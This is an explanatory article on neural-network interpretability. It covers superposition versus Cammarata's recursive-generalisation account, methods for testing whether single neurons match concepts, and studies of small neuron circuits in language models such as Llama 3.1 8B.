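Each of the four numbers mixes words with places, but there is no superposition, because there are only four combinations of word and place and their vectors are at right angles. A rotation could give each combination its own axis, but this would hide that two of the axes involve the same word, "cat". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) looks for this kind of structure in networks ranging from one that reverses lists to large language models.

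A network may also use a nonlinear code. For example, a neuron with an activation of 73 could be storing the digits 7 and 3, and no weighted sum will extract the 3. Elhage and colleagues expect networks mostly to avoid such codes because they are inefficient, but some networks do use them. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained on a repetition task. These networks learned nonlinear, onion-like representations of position.

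Lastly, a feature may need several dimensions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so both have the same projection onto Monday's direction. Someone who examines one direction at a time, whether or not it is a neuron's, will therefore see it respond to a mixture of days.

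### Is every feature a direction?

The circle of days breaks the rule that adding vectors combines features. Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday is at about (−0.22, 0.97), so their sum is (0.78, 0.97), which points in the direction of Tuesday. This isn't a serious problem for the superposition argument, because a network can pack planes into a space much as it packs single directions. As Hewitt notes, the days are still easy to read with linear methods. We have to look for a subspace instead of a single direction.

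Hewitt's own experiments challenge the hypothesis more directly. He used gradient descent to find vectors that steer language models. In one experiment, he trained a single vector to steer for four different tasks depending on its length. At one length, for example, it made the model's answers negative in tone. This would be impossible if a longer vector always meant more of the same feature.

In the other experiment, he trained two vectors, each steering for a different task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. So neither scaling nor adding vectors worked as the hypothesis predicts, and both the language models and the steering goals were common ones.

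It isn't hard to see how a network could respond to length in this way. Let a be the length of the vector, and suppose three ReLU neurons in a later layer contribute to the same output:

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 × ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

The result is 0 up to a length of 1, rises to 1 at a length of 2, and returns to 0 from a length of 3 onwards. Other neurons with other thresholds could respond to other ranges. Black and colleagues saw a milder case of the same problem when they scaled up the activations and their cougar turned into a cheetah.

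One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt searched for vectors with strange behaviour, and a network may never produce anything like them when it reads normal text. He replies that the usual alternatives, such as the difference between two average activations, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. He says that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it and show that the definition avoids his counterexamples.

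That is a good answer for people who steer models, since they can't assume that doubling the vector doubles the effect. It's less damaging to the superposition argument, which depends on features being directions in the activations that a network produces by itself. Hewitt's experiments concern how a network reacts when somebody adds a vector. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, which is compatible with a weaker hypothesis that many features, but not all, are directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) fits this weaker hypothesis. Steering worked better for behaviours where the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated, and the results suggest that it is unreliable where no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

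### Cammarata's rival account

The most direct challenge comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped make the original case for superposition. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had misread its main evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

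In his account, most neurons that look polysemantic started by detecting one thing and gradually came to detect related things, a process he calls *recursive generalisation*. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

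The evidence he reinterprets comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1. They found a car detector that fed into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination. He also says that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

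According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and are symmetrical, such as the front of a car or a dog's face. Later layers pass this information on to both the car and the dog circuits. Researchers mistook these neurons for dog detectors partly because of their method, which was to search for an artificial image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include far more dogs than cars, and the search tended to get stuck on images of dogs.

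A well-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, has been explained in a similar way. Cammarata's team looked at what lowers the neuron's value as well as what raises it. Reportedly, V shapes such as foxes' faces and jets of water raise it, and round shapes lower it.

Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is probably his strongest evidence against superposition as the explanation for that layer. He kept the network's size and training data the same, so a simple shortage of neurons is unlikely to have made the original layer hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds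 of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds.

For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published companion measurements on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

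This differs sharply from earlier results. Cammarata recalls that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which proposed dictionary learning as a remedy, gave the median neuron of a small model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. The same year, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends heavily on thresholds, as he says. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, so the more weak activations one includes, the more jobs the neuron seems to have. There is also no obvious rule for whether similar things, such as the same idiom in two languages, count as one job or two. Mistakes in the tools can push the number the other way. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have some unrelated jobs because the tool had checked only the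 preceding text, when often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations alone.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts allow for neurons that respond to several different things, so finding more such neurons doesn't help choose between them. The accounts differ on which features share a neuron. Under superposition, almost any two features can share one if they rarely occur together, and retraining the network from different random starting weights should often pair them differently. Under recursive generalisation, a chain of related steps connects the features that share a neuron, and researchers can look for those steps in copies of the network saved during training.

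A determined person can find a link between almost any two things, so a fair test of whether a neuron's inputs are related would need a control. One could mix inputs that activate different neurons into random groups and count how often judges still find a convincing common theme. If they find one nearly as often as for real neurons, a figure like 90% is weak evidence that the inputs to real neurons are related.

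Tracing how later layers use a feature relies less on judgement. If a network stores a feature across several neurons, some later neurons should read that combination, and projecting it out should remove the feature with little harm to other features. Cammarata's claim that nothing reads the car combination is this kind of evidence, but it concerns a single circuit.

We can also examine what each neuron adds to the residual stream. If several superposed features share a neuron, it should add a little of each whenever it fires, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and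 when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only if we ignore what it adds. The low rate counts against heavy superposition among MLP neurons, if their method can detect a small second component.

The accounts also lead to different predictions about a layer with too few neurons for its features. Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable but broader. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Many people would have expected superposition to produce neurons that mixed unrelated features, but superposition should favour rare features, and curves at different angles are common and closely related. A harder test would be to shrink a layer that handles many rare and unrelated things, such as facts about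 individual people.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the essay, finds that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. This is a reason to doubt that circuits will be small, but it doesn't show that neurons combine unrelated features. A study of the 90% estimate itself is still to come.

Both accounts may be right about different parts of a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use nearly all of their capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. She also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer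 active MLP components than there are neurons.

Her other reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression, and arithmetic supports this. The Llama model with 4,096 dimensions in its stream has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, which gives 458,752 output vectors, or 112 for every dimension. These vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, even if the neurons are readable.

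This overlap would still cause problems for anyone tracing circuits through the weights. Two unrelated units can appear strongly connected only because the vector one writes overlaps with the vector the other reads. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections *interference weights* when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They take superposition as given, and recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens. To find out which connections matter, they trained a one-layer transformer and measured how strongly each connection affects the model's output and whether it helps.

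## Testing whether single neurons match recognisable concepts

Superposition and recursive generalisation both set out to explain what neurons respond to, but finding out what a neuron responds to is harder than it sounds. A careful test has four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron.
2. Propose a description of what they share.
3. Use the description to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, and score the predictions.
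4. Do the same for random directions and for the axes of other bases.

The last step matters most when choosing a basis. If random directions score as well as neurons do, the layer may contain a lot of readable information, but there is no reason to prefer neurons over other directions. Few studies carry out all four steps.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in image classifiers. They found the held-out images that activated each neuron most, then ranked the same images by their projections onto random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron's top images were all 0s, 5s and 6s, which have a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. The top images for neurons and random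 directions also looked equally coherent in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without a score, and concluded that a layer's own axes are no better than random ones for inspecting what it represents.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, came to the opposite conclusion using a method that does give a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The neurons here are filters, each of which the network applies at every position in an image. For each one, the method finds the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marks those positions. It then compares the marked area with the area labelled for each concept, adding up both quantities over the images:

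IoU = area in both ÷ area in at least one

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. Suppose a concept covers 2% of the total image area and a neuron's marked area covers 0.5%. The IoU is 0.25 if the marked area lies entirely inside the concept, but the neuron still passes if only a fifth of that area does. That is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the match is meaningful, but most of the neuron's strong activations may be for other things.

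Bau and colleagues then rotated the last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A full random rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number fell considerably in both.

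The rotation didn't destroy any information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Brown and colleagues got a very different result with image classifiers because they rotated the values just before the nonlinearity. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the rotation came after the nonlinearity, where the next layer's weights can undo it.

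Both the 2013 and the 2017 results can be right, because a direction's top few images are a poor guide to the rest of its range. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and reaches 10, while another responds to cars and reaches only 6. On the direction halfway between their axes, the strongest dog image has a reading of 7.1 and the strongest car image 4.2. The top nine images will probably all show dogs, so the direction seems to detect only dogs. If we include every image with a reading above 4, cars appear too. Zhou and colleagues show a real case in which the top images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction matched heads less well over the whole dataset than the best single neuron did.

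The 80% figure counts distinct concepts, so ten directions that all detect sky add only one to the total. A neuron can also fail the test because its concept isn't in the dataset. People who looked at the top images found 194 of the 256 neurons in the last layer interpretable. For these neurons, they accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and a human-written one 91% of the time. In the first layer, where colours and textures dominate, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

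A network's architecture and training also affect how many detectors it has. Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers in networks that started from different random weights, but adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, reduced the number considerably even though accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons produced detectors for many more concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Both accounts of polysemantic neurons would predict the increase at 768 neurons, since a wider layer gives unrelated features more room to separate and lets broad concepts split into finer ones.

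### Neurons against directions fitted to the data

Random directions are a weak baseline for neurons, because a researcher who stops using neurons will choose directions that fit the layer's activations. Several studies have compared neurons with such directions.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced human judges with an automatic index. The index is the average similarity among the five images that score highest on a direction, as measured by a separate neural network. They checked this similarity measure against answers that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had collected from people about neurons in the image classifier ResNet50. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lower in later layers, so the rest of the study concentrates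 on an early one.

That layer has 256 neurons, so Klindt and colleagues grouped its activation vectors into 256 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons and higher than directions from the other methods they tried, including a sparse autoencoder. They also split the neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, and clustered each half separately. The two halves produced about equally good directions, which suggests that the less interpretable neurons held orderly information that was hard to see one neuron at a time.

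The comparison somewhat favours clusters, because clustering groups similar images and the index is higher when images are similar. But clusters still scored higher in a second test, which used weaker activations and required picking which of two images activates the direction. Their lead was largest when the test measured similarity by average colour, and smaller when it checked only whether category labels matched.

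Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, used human participants to compare AlexNet's neurons with its *principal components*, directions at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. For each neuron or component, they chose points along its axis and found image patches with activations close to each point. Twenty-two participants saw the patches both in the correct order and shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed smoothly from left to right. On average, participants did better with principal components in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

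Dey and colleagues also found that 42 components account for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer, while it takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. Components are bound to do better on this measure because the method chooses them to capture variance. The user study may also favour components. A point far along one neuron's axis represents a state in which that neuron is highly active and nearly all the others are inactive. Real images may never produce a state close to this, in which case the nearest patches would be poor illustrations of what the neuron does. In most layers, though, ablating the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than ablating the highest-variance neurons.

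Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these human studies, recruiting 481 people online for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The units were neurons for half of the participants and *dictionary directions*, which the researchers learned from the layer's activations, for the others.

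| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| Second, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| Third, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

The second and third experiments address a flaw in the first. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the others show dogs, a participant can choose the new fish image without noticing what the unit detects, such as scales. Colin and colleagues therefore picked weakly activating images from the same or related categories. They think this only partly solved the problem.

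If participants always answered correctly when they recognised the pattern and guessed otherwise, they would have recognised 52% of the neurons' patterns and 70% of the dictionary's in the second experiment. The dictionary had a clear advantage, but many of the neurons were readable too. The dictionary directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no reliable trend.

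The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions limits what we can conclude about a whole layer. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations for those images, and used the direction that was most often the strongest. This tests whether those images contain a cleaner pattern than the one the neuron detects. A fair comparison of two bases would need a dictionary for the full layer, which they leave to future work.

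The basis can also change which network looks more interpretable. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about level when participants judged neurons, but ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher when they judged dictionary directions. All the networks in these studies use designs from 2012 to 2015, and Cammarata found that modern improvements made the last layer of a network from that period far easier to read. The human comparisons would be worth repeating on his retrained version.

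### Automatic descriptions in language models

Text has no equivalent of a photograph with every pixel labelled, and a large language model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 both to describe neurons and to score the descriptions. First, GPT-4 reads passages together with a neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description of the neuron. Then it receives only the description and some text, and predicts the activation at each token, a step called *simulation*. The score measures how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

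Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulation of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 has a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations, although it misses the weak activation at the end. If a broader description leads the simulator to predict 10 for the second token as well, the correlation drops to 0.53. But this penalty only appears if the scored text contains something the description wrongly covers. If a neuron responds to cats and the scored passages are all about cats, "animals" will score nearly as high as "cats".

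The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. This was the project behind the 1.7% figure that Cammarata recalls. A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one, and OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4 was at least part of the problem. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when more capable models wrote the descriptions. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. But scores fell steeply as the model under study grew, according to Bau Lab's course notes *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

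Later work improved both halves of the process. In 2024 Choi and colleagues built specialised models to write and score descriptions, and used them to make a searchable database of neurons. Others replaced simulation with easier tasks for the judge. EleutherAI, a research group, describes two of them:

- In *detection*, the judge reads several passages and says which ones activate the unit. The passages that do so come from every tenth of the unit's activation range, so weak activations count too.
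- In *fuzzing*, the passages have some tokens marked, and the judge says whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the unit.

Both are cheaper than simulation, and smaller models can do detection reliably.

The explainer can also run experiments. Bau Lab describes MAIA, a system that proposes inputs for a neuron in a vision model, looks at the activations and designs new inputs to test its explanation. Tigges and colleagues used agents in a similar way on neurons in a Qwen language model, and reported much better descriptions than the 2023 project produced. Given a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

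Random text is a fairly easy comparison, however. Suppose one ordinary passage in a thousand strongly activates the neuron, and the judge misclassifies 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, but it would also pick about 5,000 that don't. The description contains information about the neuron, but we couldn't use it to reliably pick out the passages that activate the neuron in ordinary text. Passages about closely related topics would be a harder test.

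We also can't tell from the 95% figure whether neurons are a better basis than others. To test that, the same agents would need to describe random directions and dictionary latents, with the same effort and scoring. Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary latents in blind ratings of a one-layer model, and the latents did much better.

### Starting from the concept

In sparse probing, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues used in 2023, the researcher starts from a property, such as whether a text is in French, rather than from a neuron. The researcher labels a set of texts for that property and trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from only k neurons. If one neuron predicts it almost as well as the whole layer does, the layer may have a neuron for French. If accuracy keeps rising as k goes from 1 to 10 to 100, the information is spread over many neurons.

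The labels make the score objective, but with so many neurons to choose from, some can match the labels by chance. Suppose each of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of the Llama model mentioned earlier were equally likely to activate or not on each text, regardless of language. With ten labelled texts, an average of 14 neurons would match all ten labels. The researcher therefore has to choose neurons using one set of texts and score them on another.

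A good score on new texts shows that a neuron's activation distinguishes French from the other texts in the set, but not that the neuron responds only to French. If the other texts are all English prose, a neuron that responds to both French and Python code would get a perfect score. Shone and Dunlap cite Gurnee's work among the evidence that a single neuron often activates on many unrelated inputs. A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron.

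### How the tests mislead

Many descriptions of a neuron are based on the few inputs that activate it most, as in the dog and car example. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations account for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations are often very different. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single one. Tigges and colleagues seem to disagree, as they found that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active.

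The two results are closer than they look. Tigges and colleagues call a neuron "strongly active" when its activation is in the top 3% or, for negative activations, the bottom 3%. In a million tokens, that is 30,000 tokens at each end, so someone who reads the top 20 examples sees less than a thousandth of the strong positive activations. A neuron's important activations can therefore be strong and still look different from the few at the very top.

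A neuron that responds to both French and Python will look like a French neuron if the dataset contains no code. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire results, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts those results are based on and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. These tests would be useful because people often want to interpret a model when it is given unusual input.

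Even a perfect description of a neuron's inputs can leave out its effect. The Llama neuron discussed earlier adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, but Shone and Dunlap point out that its automatic description, produced by Choi and colleagues' method, doesn't mention "John". Jing Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that neuron descriptions fail causal checks.

A score can also include a unit's effects. *Intervention scoring*, one of the methods in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tests whether a description explains the effects of changing the unit. It showed that some dictionary latents missed by other scores were interpretable. In a related test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and then filled in its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The result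 is better evidence than a correlation because the test gives more weight to errors where the model depends on the neuron.

Whether a neuron matches a single concept depends partly on what counts as one concept. Zhou and colleagues show a neuron that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The first could be a neuron for four-legged animals, or a polysemantic neuron that responds to two separate concepts. Their dataset doesn't provide a neutral answer, because its creators had to decide which words to merge and which to leave out. Even a neuron that responds to one clear pattern can get two names. The automatic method labelled one such neuron "crosswalk", while a person had labelled it "horizontal lines".

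A broad enough description will cover almost anything, and *NeuronScope* (2026) warns that forcing a single description on a polysemantic neuron produces vague generalisations. The 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B also depends on how broad a description can be. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by first grouping a neuron's activations according to which earlier neurons cause them and how later neurons use the output, and only then checking whether the texts in each group have similar meanings. By this measure, most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, although some are still polysemantic.

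## Testing whether small sets of neurons carry a language model's behaviour

A good description of a neuron predicts when it activates, but the model may not need that neuron for anything. Researchers can also start with a behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject, and look for a small set of neurons that produces it.

Reports of success with this approach can involve three different claims:

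- *Sparse*: only a small share of the neurons matters on any one input.
- *Sufficient*: a particular small set of neurons reproduces the behaviour after somebody ablates the others.
- *Describable*: a short description explains what each neuron does.

None of these implies the others. A model might use only 5% of its neurons on each token but a different 5% every time, so no small fixed set would be sufficient. Six neurons could be sufficient for a behaviour even if nobody can work out what any of them detects. And every neuron could have a clear description in a model that needs 100,000 of them to predict the next word.

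### Estimating what each neuron contributes

Ablating all 458,752 MLP neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 one at a time would take that many runs for every input. *Attribution* methods estimate all the effects together from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a neuron's activation changes. The simplest version is:

score = change in the activation × gradient of the output

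The change in a neuron's activation can be measured from zero or from its activation on a contrasting sentence. If the activation changes by 3 and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

This estimate fails when the effect levels off. Suppose the output rises by the same amount as a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even though ablating the neuron would lower the output by 1. *Integrated gradients* fixes this by averaging the gradient over points between the two activations, here 0 and 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of that range and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying it by the change in activation, 3, gives the correct score of 1. However, each point needs its own backward pass through the model, and the estimates can be noisy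 in deep models.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at around the same time and applied it to individual neurons. It computes gradients as if the model were linear around the current input:

1. RMSNorm divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector. RelP treats that number as fixed.
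2. Attention takes a weighted average over positions. RelP treats the weights as fixed.
3. In a gated neuron, σ(g) is g times a number between 0 and 1. RelP treats that number as fixed too, and splits the credit for the product of σ(g) and u equally between the two.

In the earlier example of a gated neuron, g was 4, u was 2 and the activation was 7.86. The fixed number is 0.982, since 0.982 × 4 × 2 is 7.86. RelP credits g and u with 3.93 each, which adds up to the activation. With ordinary gradients the scores would add up to about 16, so each gated layer would inflate the total.

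RelP can still give a score of zero to a neuron whose effect has levelled off. The case for using it therefore depends on how well the neurons it chooses preserve the model's behaviour when researchers ablate the others in the original, nonlinear model.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues ran this test on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences follow four templates, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", and each is paired with a version that changes the subject's number. They measured m, the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its raw score for the wrong one. They used 300 pairs from each template to find the highest-scoring units, and 40 new pairs to test them.

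To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation. Two ratios summarise the result, where m₀ is the value of m after ablating every unit:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) ÷ (m for the full model − m₀)  
completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) ÷ (m for the full model − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If m is 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

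Both numbers are necessary because models often have backups. If either of two groups of neurons could determine the verb on its own, a circuit containing just one group would have a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness would also be 1, because the other group would still determine the verb after the ablation.

This experiment used integrated gradients to find the hundredfold difference between circuits built on MLP activations and on MLP outputs. With that method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. Switching to RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison was fair to the SAEs, since their circuits could also include the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.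 Neuron circuits were also much smaller than the alternatives when Arora and colleagues searched for circuits without the contrasting sentences, which matters because many behaviours have no obvious contrasting case.

A circuit also includes the connections between its units, and it needs far more connections than neurons. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

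The 200 neurons account for the difference between "is" and "are", but not for everything the model does to arrive at a verb. This is because attention keeps running and the other neurons stay at their averages, which preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Agreement is a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had already traced these steps in a different model, using units from a learned dictionary.

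In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. From these, Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people selected the neurons by their descriptions and left out 234 others. Steering gives more independent evidence. Scaling the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

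One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect on its own. Its automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Across 50 questions of this kind, Arora and colleagues scaled its activation to levels between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that the neuron matters for the final step, but it doesn't show that the neuron is sufficient, because the other neurons were still active and some of them must have supplied "Texas".

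### Do the same neurons return on other inputs?

A circuit can pass these tests on average without describing how the model handles each example. It can also contain neurons that the model needs for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included two-digit addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions.

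For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units that made this list for at least half of the examples. They then calculated two quantities:

- *Reuse* is the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.
- The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other tasks.

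They did this for single neurons and for larger components, namely attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same large components appear in the circuits for nearly every example, but they reveal little about the task, because ablating another task's circuit harms performance about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, though most of their neurons change from one example to the next.

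The 4% figure probably makes neurons look worse than they are. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% is at least 22,900 of them, far more than the 200 in the agreement circuit. Many will have scores close to zero, and there is no reason to expect those to recur. The few that did recur were important. Ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating equally many random neurons did, and the difference was roughly half of the model's accuracy. However, reuse stayed low even for circuits of 1%, so unimportant neurons may not fully explain the low figure.

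Ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged on only one task, in which the model had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier explained this behaviour in GPT-2 using attention heads alone, so it may not depend much on MLP neurons.

The choice of attribution method also strongly affects which neurons are selected. For the same task, on average only 16% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both. Using SAE latents instead of neurons didn't solve either problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried it. The latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

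### Starting from the neurons instead of the task

Some inconsistency could arise because people define the tasks. "Multiple-choice science questions" is a natural category for us, but a model may answer them using many smaller operations that each occur in other kinds of text too. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for neurons that work together across ordinary text, and only then examined what those neurons do. Most of the team works at Goodfire, the company behind Cammarata's essay.

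The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log probability, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance.

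For example, suppose two neurons are each on the list for 1% of prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 of the ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The method links two neurons only if their count is at least eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance, which in this example is a count of about 1,250 or more. A standard algorithm then divides the network of links into *communities* of neurons. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

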